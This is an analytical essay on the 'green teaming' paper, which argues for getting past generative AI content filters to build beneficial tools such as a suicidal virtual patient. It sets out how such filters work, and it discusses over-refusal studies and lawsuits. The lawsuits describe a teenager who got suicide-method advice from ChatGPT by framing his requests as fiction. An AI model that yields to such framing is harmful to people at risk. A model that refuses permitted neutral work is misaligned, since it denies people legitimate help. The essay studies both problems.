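# Haiyi Zhu and Colleagues on Green Teaming Generative AI

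## What is green teaming, and what is the argument for it?

Green teaming means getting past a generative model's content filter to create a use that benefits specific people or groups. A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images or computer code on request, and its content filter is whatever stops it from producing certain material. Logan Stapleton, Jordan Taylor, Sarah Fox, Tongshuang Wu and Haiyi Zhu coined the term in *Seeing Seeds Beyond Weeds*, a short paper that they released as a preprint in May 2023 and then presented as a poster at a workshop on deployable generative AI at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They illustrate the idea with a chatbot that plays a suicidal person so that trainees can practise supporting one, deliberately faulty code for programming students, and satirical pictures of anti-LGBTQ+ politicians in drag.

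Stapleton was then at the University of Minnesota and the other four at Carnegie Mellon University. Zhu, who works on human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computer systems and how those systems affect them), is the last author, a position computer scientists usually give to a senior adviser. In a June 2026 CV, Zhu lists Stapleton as a former doctoral student co-advised with Steven Wu, and Taylor as one co-advised with Fox. The CV puts the green teaming paper, which does not test a hypothesis, under "Lightly-Reviewed" work, so the paper is best read as a position with three illustrations.

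### How a model comes to withhold content

Stapleton and colleagues use "content filter" to mean at least four different things, and their argument is much more convincing for some of these meanings than for others.

The most visible is a written usage policy, which *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes as a company's rules on what people may do with its AI systems. The rules usually forbid more than the law does, and the company can enforce them by closing accounts or going to court. The version of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* before a November 2026 update forbade the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide and self-harm, which is much narrower than forbidding all talk of suicide. Someone who trains crisis volunteers could comply with that rule and still find that a model will not discuss suicide.

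That can happen because the model learned to refuse. Developers collect possible answers, have people or another model mark the better ones, and adjust the model to favour answers like those. If the raters kept preferring a polite refusal to frank talk of suicide, the model learns to refuse, and it contains no list of topics that anyone could edit.

Other safeguards sit outside the model. OpenAI's 2023 *DALL·E 3 System Card* listed ChatGPT's own refusals separately from classifiers, which are programs that sort incoming prompts into acceptable and unacceptable. OpenAI's 2026 *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a longer series of checks. A language model first checks the request against policy. A second system, the monitor, then inspects the text and images going into the image generator and finally the picture it produces, so a request that passes the first check can still fail the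 last.

Sometimes a model is also better at one task than another. No policy forbade Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs, from producing faulty code, but its training favoured correct programs. Stapleton and colleagues found that language models struggled to produce the particular mistakes a teacher might ask for, and they treat this tendency as the same kind of obstacle as a ban. Most engineers would not call it a filter, and the remedies differ. A company can rewrite a policy, or switch off an outside check for one customer, without changing the model. A learned refusal or tendency can be overcome only by more training or by a user who finds a way round it.

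### The difference from red teaming

The name plays on red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an attacker to find and fix its weaknesses. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, trace the practice from military war games through computer security to large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explains in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* that the team usually attacks a model with various prompts to see whether it will generate harmful content, then adds safeguards, such as filters that block that content.

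A green team may use the same techniques as a red team, such as giving the model a character to play. But a red team reports gaps in the filter so that the developer can close them, while a green team needs a gap to stay open because the tool it is building depends on it. The two can conflict even when everyone involved means well, because any fix that follows a successful red-team exercise may break something a green team has made.

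The definition of green teaming therefore depends on an intention and a benefit to someone in particular, not on technique. A developer who sees only the request cannot verify the intention or the benefit. Stapleton and colleagues also describe green teaming as "a mode of critique". They see looking for good uses that a filter prevents as a way to find out what the filter's makers value.

### The argument from context

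Set out in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Risk is not harm. Risky content has some chance of doing harm, and often does none.
2. The same content can help one person and hurt another, depending on who uses it and in what setting.
3. A general filter sorts content without knowing the setting.
4. It therefore blocks good uses along with bad ones.
5. The uses it blocks reveal its makers' values.

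The argument starts with a definition that is hard to object to, which Stapleton and colleagues borrow from Leon Derczynski and co-authors. They then point out that talk of suicide can teach a volunteer how to respond to a person in distress, but is dangerous coming from a chatbot that encourages a user to die. They want developers to ask, "To whom is this content harmful and in what contexts?" rather than whether content is harmful in itself.

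The paper is not quite consistent about where the harm lies. Its opening pages sort uses by whether they generate harmful content, as though the harm were in the content itself. In the last section, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they had assumed this, and they locate the harm in the use instead. The later view is the one worth defending. They also accept its awkward consequence, which is that "beneficial" always needs a "for whom", since mocking a politician may benefit the people whom that politician's laws target and harm the politician.

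The third step is now the most dated. In April 2026, OpenAI's system card for *ChatGPT Images 2.0* described the monitor as trained to reason about content policies. In the card for version 2.5, OpenAI says that the monitor also reasons about "prompt intent", and reports moving its evaluations away from "raw taxonomy-matching" (checking whether an image falls under a listed category) and towards the risk of an actually harmful result. So it is no longer fair to say that every general filter ignores context. But the monitor has to infer intent from the words and pictures it receives. It cannot confirm that a user runs a training course, and someone with bad motives can claim to run one. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Filters use some of the context, but they often lack the part that determines whether a use is good.

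Stapleton and colleagues qualify the fourth step by noting that blocking comes in degrees. Green teaming deals with content that is difficult but not impossible to obtain.

The fifth step depends on a distinction between explicit and implicit values. Explicit values appear in a policy, such as the ban on images of public figures in OpenAI's 2023 rules. Implicit values show only in what a model tends to produce or avoid, such as Codex's tendency to write correct programs. Zhu and colleagues propose to measure implicit values by noticing which uses a model makes difficult, especially beneficial ones. This seems a good way to find questions about a model's values, but too quick a way to answer them. OpenAI wanted Codex to write programs that work, so Codex performs poorly when asked for deliberate mistakes. That hardly shows that the company opposed teaching students to debug. A use may be blocked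 because of a value, as a side effect of some other aim, or because nobody thought of it, and the blocking alone does not show which.

### The debt to earlier work on marginalised groups

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge an earlier form of this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). Bender and colleagues criticised how developers cleaned the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. The developers discarded any page that contained one of about 400 "bad" words, mostly related to sex. Bender and colleagues warned that this would reduce the amount of text from online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people. The training data would then contain less writing in which marginalised people reclaim slurs or describe themselves positively.

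They were writing about training data, the text a model learns from. Stapleton and colleagues apply the passage to limits on what a finished model will produce, and quote it as though it already covered them. Filtering training data and filtering outputs share a weakness, so the extension is reasonable, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) provide evidence about the first in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, which compared versions of C4 with and without the word list. They estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model trained on tweets, and found that the list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Among the identity terms they tracked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In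 a sample of 100,000 discarded documents, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, and the others included clusters about medicine, science, law and politics. When the researchers read a small sample of discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% and 36% respectively to be inoffensive or non-sexual, so the list often removed what its makers meant it to remove. These figures show that a filter that ignores context can make mistakes much more often for some groups than for others. A monitor that reads whole requests may behave differently from a crude word list.

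Stapleton and colleagues broaden the criticism of the values in content filters. As far as they knew, earlier critics had considered only the harm to marginalised people, for example when a filter removes reclaimed slurs, whereas the argument from context covers any good use, including a programming class. Their more original claim is that developers treat suicidal or LGBTQ people mainly as subjects to protect, and overlook them as "agentic designers", people who might want to build something with the model themselves. Stapleton, who writes in the paper about living with suicidal thoughts, designed the training chatbot partly from that experience, and the team argues that the model's reluctance to discuss suicide excluded exactly the kind of person it was meant to protect.

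### What the argument leaves open

If all five steps hold, a general filter will block some good uses. It could still do more good than harm, and reflecting on context cannot settle whether it does. If a filter stops a hundred requests and ninety-five of them had a decent purpose, it may still be worth having if the other five were dangerous enough, but probably not if they were merely tasteless. Deciding takes evidence of how often the filter prevents harm and how serious that harm is, and of how often it blocks content that is acceptable or useful in its setting (over-moderation) and what people lose as a result.

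Developers do sometimes measure both. The *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers image generation, describes an automatic test that OpenAI built from thousands of its red teamers' conversations. With checks on prompts and outputs alone, the system avoided forbidden content 95.5% of the time and wrongful refusals 94.1% of the time. When OpenAI let the chat model refuse as well, the first figure rose to 97.1% and the second fell to 85.6%. The extra layer removed roughly a third of the remaining violations and more than doubled the wrongful refusals. Whether it was worth adding depends on how bad the prevented images were, which the rates do not measure. A test built from attacks is also a poor guide to how the system handles ordinary requests.

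Such figures are also hard to use in judging green teaming because OpenAI counted a refusal as wrongful only when the request complied with OpenAI's own policies. If a policy forbids a valuable use, blocking that use counts as a success, so the figures leave out the losses that most concern Stapleton and colleagues.

The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 covers less. On prompts that OpenAI designed to provoke violations, the main model showed an unsafe image 1.09% of the time, compared with 1.64% for the previous version, a difference that is not statistically significant. The card gives no rate of wrongful refusals, and a system that blocked every request would score perfectly on the unsafe-image measure. Some evidence of wrongful refusals comes from users. *Moderation at the Crossroads*, from the University of Chicago Data Science Institute, summarises a study of more than a thousand Reddit posts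 about moderation in generative AI tools. The people posting generally agreed that the tools blocked plainly malicious content well, but complained that they often blocked innocent creative work too, such as violence in historical fiction. People who post about filters are more likely than most to have had a request blocked, so the posts show that over-moderation happens but not how common it is.

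All of these measures also require someone to decide beforehand what counts as harmful. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse the collections of hostile prompts that red teaming relies on, and asked how they decide. Those who reused a collection mostly adopted its definition of harm. One drew on a set that sorts malicious questions into 14 categories. Another filtered conversations with OpenAI's moderation tool and then with a second company's classifier, so the two tools' thresholds determined what counted as harmful. People who started from scratch had to choose for themselves. One team working on social stigmas kept the ones that looked reasonable to them and to people living in the United States.

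The interviewees knew that context mattered. One could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Another wondered whether fictional bomb-making instructions should count as harmful when nobody could use them. Yet the question of "risk for whom" often went unaddressed, and none of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming language models. This supports the third step of the argument fairly directly, at the stage where people define harm, before any filter runs.

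The support has limits. Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so companies may define harm more or less carefully than the study suggests. The study is also not fully independent of the green teaming paper, since Zhu's list of publications includes a 2023 workshop paper that Zhu and Stapleton wrote with three of the study's four authors. One of the study's findings, though, does not depend on a theory of context. A participant's laboratory had to generate harmful text for its safety research, so OpenAI flagged it for breaking the terms of use, and it lost access to OpenAI's models.

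## What did the paper's three cases show?

Stapleton and colleagues built the suicide-support chatbot and the generator of faulty programs themselves, and they found the drag pictures on Instagram. Only the chatbot clearly fits their definition of green teaming, which requires getting past a content filter. They chose their examples rather than sampling blocked requests, and they did not measure the benefit of any of them. The cases therefore show that such uses exist, but not how common or valuable they are. Other researchers, and some of the same ones, have since tested systems much like the chatbot and the program generator, so there is now some evidence of their value.

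### A chatbot that plays a suicidal person

The chatbot is a virtual patient, a type of training program, and does not give therapy. Role play can be an especially effective way to learn suicide support, but in-depth role play requires a trained professional. Online courses mostly use multiple-choice questions and fixed dialogue trees, whereas a language model can respond to whatever the trainee types.

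The team used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2022, the model would use explicit language about suicide only if the user asked about it explicitly. By the time the team submitted the paper in 2023, the model would not play the part when simply told to be suicidal. Asked how it felt, it replied that a language model has no feelings. Stapleton and colleagues count both behaviors as filtering. The earlier one is better evidence that the model filtered talk of suicide, because the later one may have come from training not to claim feelings of any kind. The paper reports no comparison with another character, such as a cheerful one.

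The team got past the barrier with techniques from red teaming. They gave the model a detailed character, a stated level of distress and sample replies. This produced one patient with milder suicidal thoughts and another in crisis, who could answer questions about its plans in more detail than the team had written. Trainees need to practise asking such questions, but a company would understandably hesitate to offer a model that answers them.

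The first of the design's three aims was realism, so the team gave each patient an age, a home life, sources of stress and past experiences that shaped how it talked. They also set how long its replies usually were and how soon it would mention suicide.

To make the severity accurate, the team next used the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to grade suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The milder patient stayed at the two lowest levels of suicidal thinking, a wish to be dead and non-specific thoughts of suicide. Its instructions also listed feelings it did not have, to stop it drifting into a crisis the trainee was not ready for.

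The last aim was to control the difficulty of the conversation, which depended partly on severity and partly on how much the patient resisted. Some patients opened up only after the trainee had built some trust, and some balked at the suggestion of calling a hotline.

A clinical scale can set how severe a patient's suicidal thoughts are, but it is a poor guide to how people talk about them. Stapleton therefore wrote much of the patient's language from personal experience of suicidal thoughts, and drew on *Live Through This*, a collection of suicidal people's accounts. The patient's wariness of professionals came from Stapleton's past attempts to get help, some of which had ended badly. The team also had a political reason for working this way, which was to "demedicalize" suicidality. They argue that psychiatry often dismisses what suicidal people know about themselves. The method probably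 makes the patient sound less like a textbook. But a character based so heavily on one person's history may not be typical of the people a trainee will meet, and only tests with other people could show whether it is typical.

The paper's only evidence that the chatbot works is a pair of conversations between Stapleton and the two patients. The team reports no trial with trainees.

### Later research on virtual patients

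In *Using GenAI to Train Mental Health Professionals in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), Elyoseph and colleagues did test a simulator on its intended users. Each of 43 mental health professionals interviewed a simulated patient, assessed the risk of suicide and received feedback. Before and after, they rated their confidence in assessing risk on an 11-point scale. The average rose from 6.0 to 6.4, a small but statistically significant gain. Their willingness to treat suicidal patients rose from 4.76 to 5.00, which could be due to chance. The study had no control group, and people may feel more confident after any practice, whether or not they have improved. The participants liked the simulator but worried about relying on it too much, and thought that training still needed human supervision.

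Zhu turned virtual patients into a larger research programme. Zhu's CV lists a $1,177,543 grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health, running from August 2024 to May 2028, to train mental health supporters with virtual patients and automated feedback. Zhu leads the project, and Tongshuang Wu, who co-wrote the green teaming paper with Zhu, is an investigator.

The grant helped fund the Adaptive Virtual Patient, which Zhu and co-authors describe in *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026). The problem they addressed was almost the reverse of the one in 2022. A model given a patient's whole story in its instructions tends to reveal it too soon, including any suicidal thoughts, so the trainee doesn't have to earn the patient's trust.

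Their solution takes the decision about what to reveal away from the model that writes the patient's replies. After each message from the trainee, a language model scores it from 0 to 2 on three parts of empathy: interpretation (understanding what the patient feels), emotional reaction (expressing warmth or concern) and reflection (restating or building on what the patient said). It gives a fourth score for exploration, which means inviting the patient to say more. The program then calculates

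points = 0.15 + interpretation + emotional reaction + reflection + 3 × exploration

and, after adding a little random noise, multiplies the result by 0.2 and adds it to a running total. Below 4.5 the patient stays guarded. From 4.5 it shares personal details, and from 10 it may disclose trauma or suicidal thoughts. The model that writes the replies receives only the facts that belong to the current level, so it has no secrets to give away early.

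The weights come from an earlier statistical analysis of about 2,000 hours of real psychotherapy, in which empathy and exploration had roughly equal effects on how much patients disclosed. The designers therefore gave exploration as much weight as the three parts of empathy combined. A message that scores zero adds only 0.03 to the total, so a trainee would need about 150 of them to move the patient. But a message with full marks for exploration and none for empathy adds 1.23, so four are enough. The researchers acknowledge that a trainee can make progress by repeating one skill.

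They tested the system in 80 sessions with 13 licensed practitioners and 7 clinical students. Each participant talked to a guarded simulated patient and a talkative one, both in an adaptive version and in a version that ran on a prompt alone, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 (guarded) to 3 (highly open), the adaptive patients' average openness rose from 1.03 at the start of a session to 1.75 at the end. The prompt-only patients began at 1.72 and finished at 1.68.

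This comparison favored the new design because the prompt-only patients had all the sensitive material from the start and no instruction to hold it back. The researchers therefore replayed the trainees' messages to a prompt-only patient that was instructed to open up gradually. It still disclosed sensitive material in 42% of its turns, compared with 15% for the adaptive patient. This test is fairer, although trainees in a replay cannot respond to what the new patient says.

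A more serious worry is that a trainee could reasonably conclude from the adaptive patient that good questions work and sympathy is optional. In the live sessions, exploration predicted how much more the patient disclosed from one turn to the next, while empathy had practically no effect. Participants also did not always notice the adaptation. They rated the guarded character's responsiveness to empathy at 2.70 out of 5 in the adaptive version and 3.20 in the prompt-only version, though that difference may be chance. They rated the talkative character as more realistic in the adaptive version, at 4.55 against 4.20. The researchers did not measure whether anyone became better at supporting patients.

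### Faulty programs for students to debug

The programming case started from students' need to practice finding mistakes, because they increasingly write programs with AI systems that make mistakes. A language model could supply faulty programs for this practice, but models struggled to produce particular faults on request, so Stapleton and colleagues stopped asking for them. Instead, they set the model's output to be as random as possible, collected many attempts at the same problem and kept the ones that went wrong.

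Unfiltered wrong answers make a poor set of exercises, because many will contain the same mistake. The team therefore ran each program on a test suite, a set of inputs with known right answers, and removed programs that behaved alike. Suppose, for example, that the task is to count the passing marks in a list, where a pass is 50 or more. The model produces five programs, and the test suite contains three lists.

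| Program | 40, 60 (answer: 1) | 50 (answer: 1) | 70, 30, 80 (answer: 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | Discard, no fault |
| B: counts only marks above 50 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Keep |
| C: same fault as B, in different code | 1 | 0 | 2 | Discard, behaves like B |
| D: ignores the last mark | 0 | 0 | 1 | Keep |
| E: stops at the first fail | 0 | 1 | 1 | Keep |

The final step is to choose a program for a particular student. Suppose the student has written only one test, the list 30, 70. That test exposes D and E, which both answer 0 instead of 1, but B passes it. The system would give this student B, because the student has not thought to try a mark of exactly 50. It would also favour faults like those the student had struggled with before. The process depends heavily on the quality of the test suite. Without the list that contains only 50, D and E would look identical,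 and the system would discard one.

Wu and three other researchers developed the idea into a teaching system called HypoCompass. *How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes how a student plays a teaching assistant and helps simulated classmates whose programs do not work. The student writes tests, then picks the right explanation of each fault from several candidates. HypoCompass turns each program's passes and failures into a row of ones and zeros, and selects programs whose rows differ widely. In the example above, B and E have opposite results on all three tests, so they would make the best pair. Programs with similar rows are useful too, because the explanation of one program's fault makes a plausible wrong answer for the other.

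Ma and colleagues also encountered the tendency to produce correct programs, which the green teaming paper describes. When they told a model to repair one fault and leave the others alone, it almost always repaired everything. They cut the unwanted repairs by 70% by presenting the task as translating an instruction into a small code change.

They then tested 19 novices before and after using HypoCompass, all within about an hour. Scores rose by 11.7% and completion time fell by 13.6%, both statistically significant changes. People had written the faults in the tests, so the students were not just learning to recognise patterns in model-written faults. But there was no control group, and some of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice. HypoCompass also appears to save teachers a lot of time. Checking and editing a set of generated exercises took 15 minutes, while an experienced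 teaching assistant needed about an hour to write one, though only two assistants took part in the comparison.

Researchers outside the green teaming group ran a larger classroom study. In *BugSpotter*, Pădurean, Denny and Singla (2024) gave 741 students on an introductory course at the University of Auckland a mix of exercises written by language models and by an instructor. Students were slightly better at finding the fault in the instructor's exercises, but the difference was not significant. This shows that the two kinds are similarly difficult, but not that students learn equally from both. The researchers had also picked out good generated exercises beforehand.

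Pădurean and colleagues got their faulty programs by asking for them. They requested ten at a time, each with a single fault, and on average five or six passed automatic checks. No policy blocked the requests, and the original procedure was to sample until enough mistakes turned up, so it is harder to describe the case as getting past a filter. The case is a weak example of a content filter doing damage, but a good one of finding a use for a model's flaws, which Stapleton and colleagues also count as part of green teaming.

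### Politicians in drag

The third case is an Instagram account called "Rupublicans", which attracted news coverage in April 2023. It published pictures of anti-LGBTQ+ politicians in drag, including one of Florida governor Ron DeSantis in a library. Its creator and his husband, who made the pictures with the image generator Midjourney, told an interviewer that they wanted to poke fun at right-wing politicians and their policies against drag and LGBTQ+ people. Stapleton and colleagues place the account in the tradition of political cartoons, which used to require the ability to draw.

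They then compare two companies' rules. Midjourney banned images that people might find offensive or abusive because they seemed racist, homophobic, disturbing or derogatory to a community. The team concluded that this rule allowed the pictures. OpenAI banned harassment, which it defined to include mocking an individual, and all images of public figures, so the pictures would have broken both rules. The team prefers Midjourney's approach because it specifies the wrongs it is meant to prevent. In their view, protecting every politician equally favors those who already hold power.

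Their reading of Midjourney's rule is plausible but generous. The word "disturbing" could cover a great deal, and a moderator who disliked the account could have used it. The alternative also has a problem that the paper does not discuss. A company that allows people to mock only oppressors has to decide who the oppressors are.

OpenAI has since dropped the general ban. When it released a new image generator in March 2025, it announced that it would not block pictures of adult public figures. Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*, called this policy much more permissive than the one for DALL-E. OpenAI's head of model behaviour explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, arguing that employees of AI companies should not decide what people may create and admitting that after each launch they discover uses they had never imagined. Much of the post agrees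 with Stapleton and colleagues. But OpenAI also let public figures opt out of being depicted, and politicians who dislike satire have an obvious reason to do so.

The company took a similar position on video that October, when it paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), the company acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in showing historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness.

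OpenAI's usage policy, in force since November 20, 2026, has no separate rule about images of public figures. It forbids using anyone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", as well as harassment, impersonation and political campaigning. A drawing of a politician in drag that nobody could mistake for a photograph therefore seems acceptable, unless OpenAI still counts mockery as harassment. A lifelike picture is more doubtful, because in the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI treats realistic political fakes of real people as violations, and its safety tests include requests for "compromising depictions of real people". The Rupublicans account's name and captions made the joke plain, but anyone can copy a picture and post it without them.

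On the team's own reading, the couple used a tool whose rules allowed the pictures, so they didn't have to get past a filter. The paper gives no evidence that they had tried OpenAI's generator or chosen Midjourney because of its rules. The case does illustrate the value of having a competitor with different rules, since one company may allow a use that another forbids.

OpenAI's current policy is stricter about workarounds than about satire. OpenAI forbids "circumventing our safeguards" and has no general exception for good intentions, although it may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case. Anyone who wanted to repeat the virtual-patient experiment on an OpenAI model that still refused would need to ask the company first.

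## Do filters block valuable uses, and what would looser ones cost?

Taylor, Fox and Zhu, who co-wrote the green teaming paper, later studied blocked uses with people outside the team. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists in the United States unlimited access to GPT-4, a language model, and DALL-E 3, an image generator. The group included poets, painters, sculptors and a crochet artist. The artists met online for five weeks to compare what they had made or failed to make, while the researchers logged their requests.

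### What the artists could and could not make

Many of the problems involved bodies or sex. GPT-4 wrote one artist coy, old-fashioned love poems and refused to make them more explicit. DALL-E 3 rejected a bodyworker's attempts to illustrate her work. Two artists found it harder to get pictures with women in them, and one suspected the system was checking for bare breasts. Political images were also difficult to make. One artist struggled to make images critical of the police, and another reported that an anti-police slogan produced a picture about once in 20 attempts.

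Some of the artists' complaints weren't about rejected requests. One artist asked DALL-E 3 for an image of intimacy 24 times. The model rejected five of the requests and never produced a same-sex couple. A Native American artist wanted pots in the asymmetrical style of the potter Juan Quezada, but the model kept covering them with repeating patterns. Another artist wanted something haunting but got only clean, symmetrical pictures, even after asking GPT-4 to help with the wording. No policy forbade asymmetrical pots or ugly pictures, so these are examples of implicit values.

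The same polish served other artists fairly well when they wanted something conventional. A textile artist used DALL-E 3 to sketch ideas for clients, and the crochet artist used it for reference pictures. Artists used GPT-4 to edit cover letters, tidy up fan fiction and debug a program. One artist used both models to prepare a pitch for an imaginary queer technology company, and concluded that they were very good at office work but could not imagine queer intimacy.

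DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 attempts to make an image, or 19%. Nobody judged whether each rejection was a mistake, so this figure doesn't measure wrongful refusals. Most of the artists seemed more interested in testing or breaking the models than in using them for their art, so they probably sent more provocative requests than ordinary users do. They also resubmitted rejected prompts, since the same words sometimes worked the second time. 325 repeated prompts account for 1,499 of the attempts, so a single borderline request could add several rejections. One artist made 713 attempts. The researchers set up the models through Microsoft's cloud service in February 2024, so the figure reflects old filters and may not match what ChatGPT users experienced even then.

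Taylor and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate which words were associated with rejection. The 40 words most associated with it included "female", "erotic", "police" and "cop", while the 40 most associated with acceptance included "male", "officer" and "safe". But the model estimated the effects of 2,088 words from only 2,092 attempts, many of them duplicates, so a few repeated prompts could put a word on either list. "Banana" and "milk" are on the rejection list. The contrast between "female" and "male" fits what artists said in the workshops, but it isn't independent confirmation because the log includes those artists' own prompts. The researchers warn against treating the analysis as a comprehensive audit.

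The complaint about polish led to a more systematic study, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026). It audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores how attractive an image is. Developers used the program to choose training pictures for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. One of 762 Picassos reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, compared with 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes. No African, Islamic or Egyptian work in a large museum collection reached it. Web pictures whose captions mentioned women passed more often than chance would predict, and those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ people passed less often.

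This tests implicit values better than noticing which uses seem difficult, because the auditors could score hundreds of thousands of images and then investigate how the program came to prefer some of them. About 60% of the program's training images came from an English-language photography competition site, and its creator based several design choices on his own taste. The preference for realism could have come from whatever ratings were available, without anyone deciding to exclude abstract or African art. The audit does not show that DALL-E 3 has the same preferences for the same reasons.

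### Refusals of neutral text, and silence as a risk

Testing models on material that hardly anyone would want blocked is a cleaner way to find over-moderation. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as religion, policing and abortion. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2%. These refusals are much easier to call mistakes than DALL-E 3's rejections because the text was public and mostly neutral. But repeating an encyclopedia is an unusual task, so the rates are weak evidence of how a model handles fiction or role play.

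GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 is also less clear than it looks. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the article, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models refused a little over 1% of the time. The researchers doubted that length was the real reason, because GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a long article about the persecution of Uyghurs but repeated longer ones more than 380 times. GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or a version with passages removed, and the study did not count every such reply as a refusal.

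Low average refusal rates hid some abrupt changes. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing two articles about abortion that it had previously repeated, which raised its refusal rate for the subject from zero to 20%. GPT-4.1 became stricter about abortion at around the same time. When Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one of the articles 100 more times, it refused every time, but it never refused an unrelated control article. OpenAI had announced no change, so a teacher who had built a lesson on the model would have had no warning. The researchers could not establish the cause.

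A model that says too little could also harm people at risk of suicide. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 mental health clinicians and trainees to play fictional clients talking to OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one at a time, and the clinicians assessed every reply.

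The model nearly always expressed sympathy and encouraged the client to seek help. But it invited the client to keep talking only 14% of the time, and less often as the warning signs accumulated. When a client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% at the start of a conversation and 0.8% by the seventh message. Clinicians try to do the opposite. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking people about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

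The study weakens the assumption that a more cautious reply is always safer. However, it covers only one model and people playing roles, so it cannot show that anyone felt abandoned or came to harm. It also does not show that safety training caused the withdrawal.

### Three ways to loosen a filter

Stapleton and colleagues propose keeping filters "loose", so that ordinary users would rarely come across harmful content by accident but a determined designer could still get it. They also suggest that companies license versions of a model with filters suited to a particular use, such as a ChatGPT that will talk about suicide or a DALL-E that will depict public figures. Taylor and colleagues would let users opt in to less moderation, as some search engines and social media sites do with sensitive material.

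Opting in is better than a loose filter because nobody has to trick the model. The artists had to repeat requests, find politer synonyms and disguise what they wanted, although OpenAI's policy forbade getting around its safeguards. With a loose filter, people who are good at this get the content, though they may have no better reason for wanting it than the people who give up.

Stapleton and colleagues argue for loose filters on the grounds that models should reduce unsought harm but allow sought harm. Sought harm comes from harmful content that a user deliberately asks for, and unsought harm comes from content that reaches someone who did not want it. A designer who works hard to get past a filter expects what comes out, so the researchers count any harm that results as sought and want to leave the choice to the designer.

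They credit the distinction to *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* by Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), a guide for researchers who work with harmful text. The paper does not conclude that sought harm should be allowed. Some researchers study hate speech on purpose, while others come across it in data they collected for another reason. Kirk and colleagues warn that deliberately collected material can be more dangerous because there is more of it, though researchers can prepare themselves. They recommend briefings, regular check-ins, limits on exposure and psychological support, but a person alone with a chatbot may have none of these.

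### When the person asking is the person at risk

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. According to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025), which cited the New York Times, ChatGPT repeatedly suggested he contact a helpline, but he got past its safeguards by saying he was writing a story. DW reported that ChatGPT described suicide methods as long as he claimed the questions were not about himself. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT usually warned researchers at a watchdog group about risky behaviour, but gave them detailed harmful advice once they said it was for a presentation or a school project.

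A green team gives the same sort of reason, since a virtual patient is also fictional. If a trainer, a novelist and a teenager in danger all say they are writing a story, the model may have no way to tell them apart. A filter loose enough to allow the trainer's and novelist's requests will often allow the teenager's too.

The distinction between sought and unsought harm makes this worse, because Raine asked for the content, and a suicidal person may ask for exactly what puts them in danger. OpenAI made a similar argument in its reply to the lawsuit, denying responsibility and blaming his "misuse" of ChatGPT and circumvention of its safety measures, according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*, a summary of NBC News's reporting. Anyone who defends loose filters because users choose what they get has to explain why that defence would not work equally well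 here.

Nobody has proved that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In an Oman Observer account of the case, the suicide prevention researcher Jonathan Singer said of people's reasons for thinking about suicide that "it's rarely one thing". But the objection depends only on the fact that users can get dangerous help by giving a harmless explanation, and the watchdog's tests support that independently of the lawsuit.

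Other families have since made related allegations. A Canadian mother sued in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

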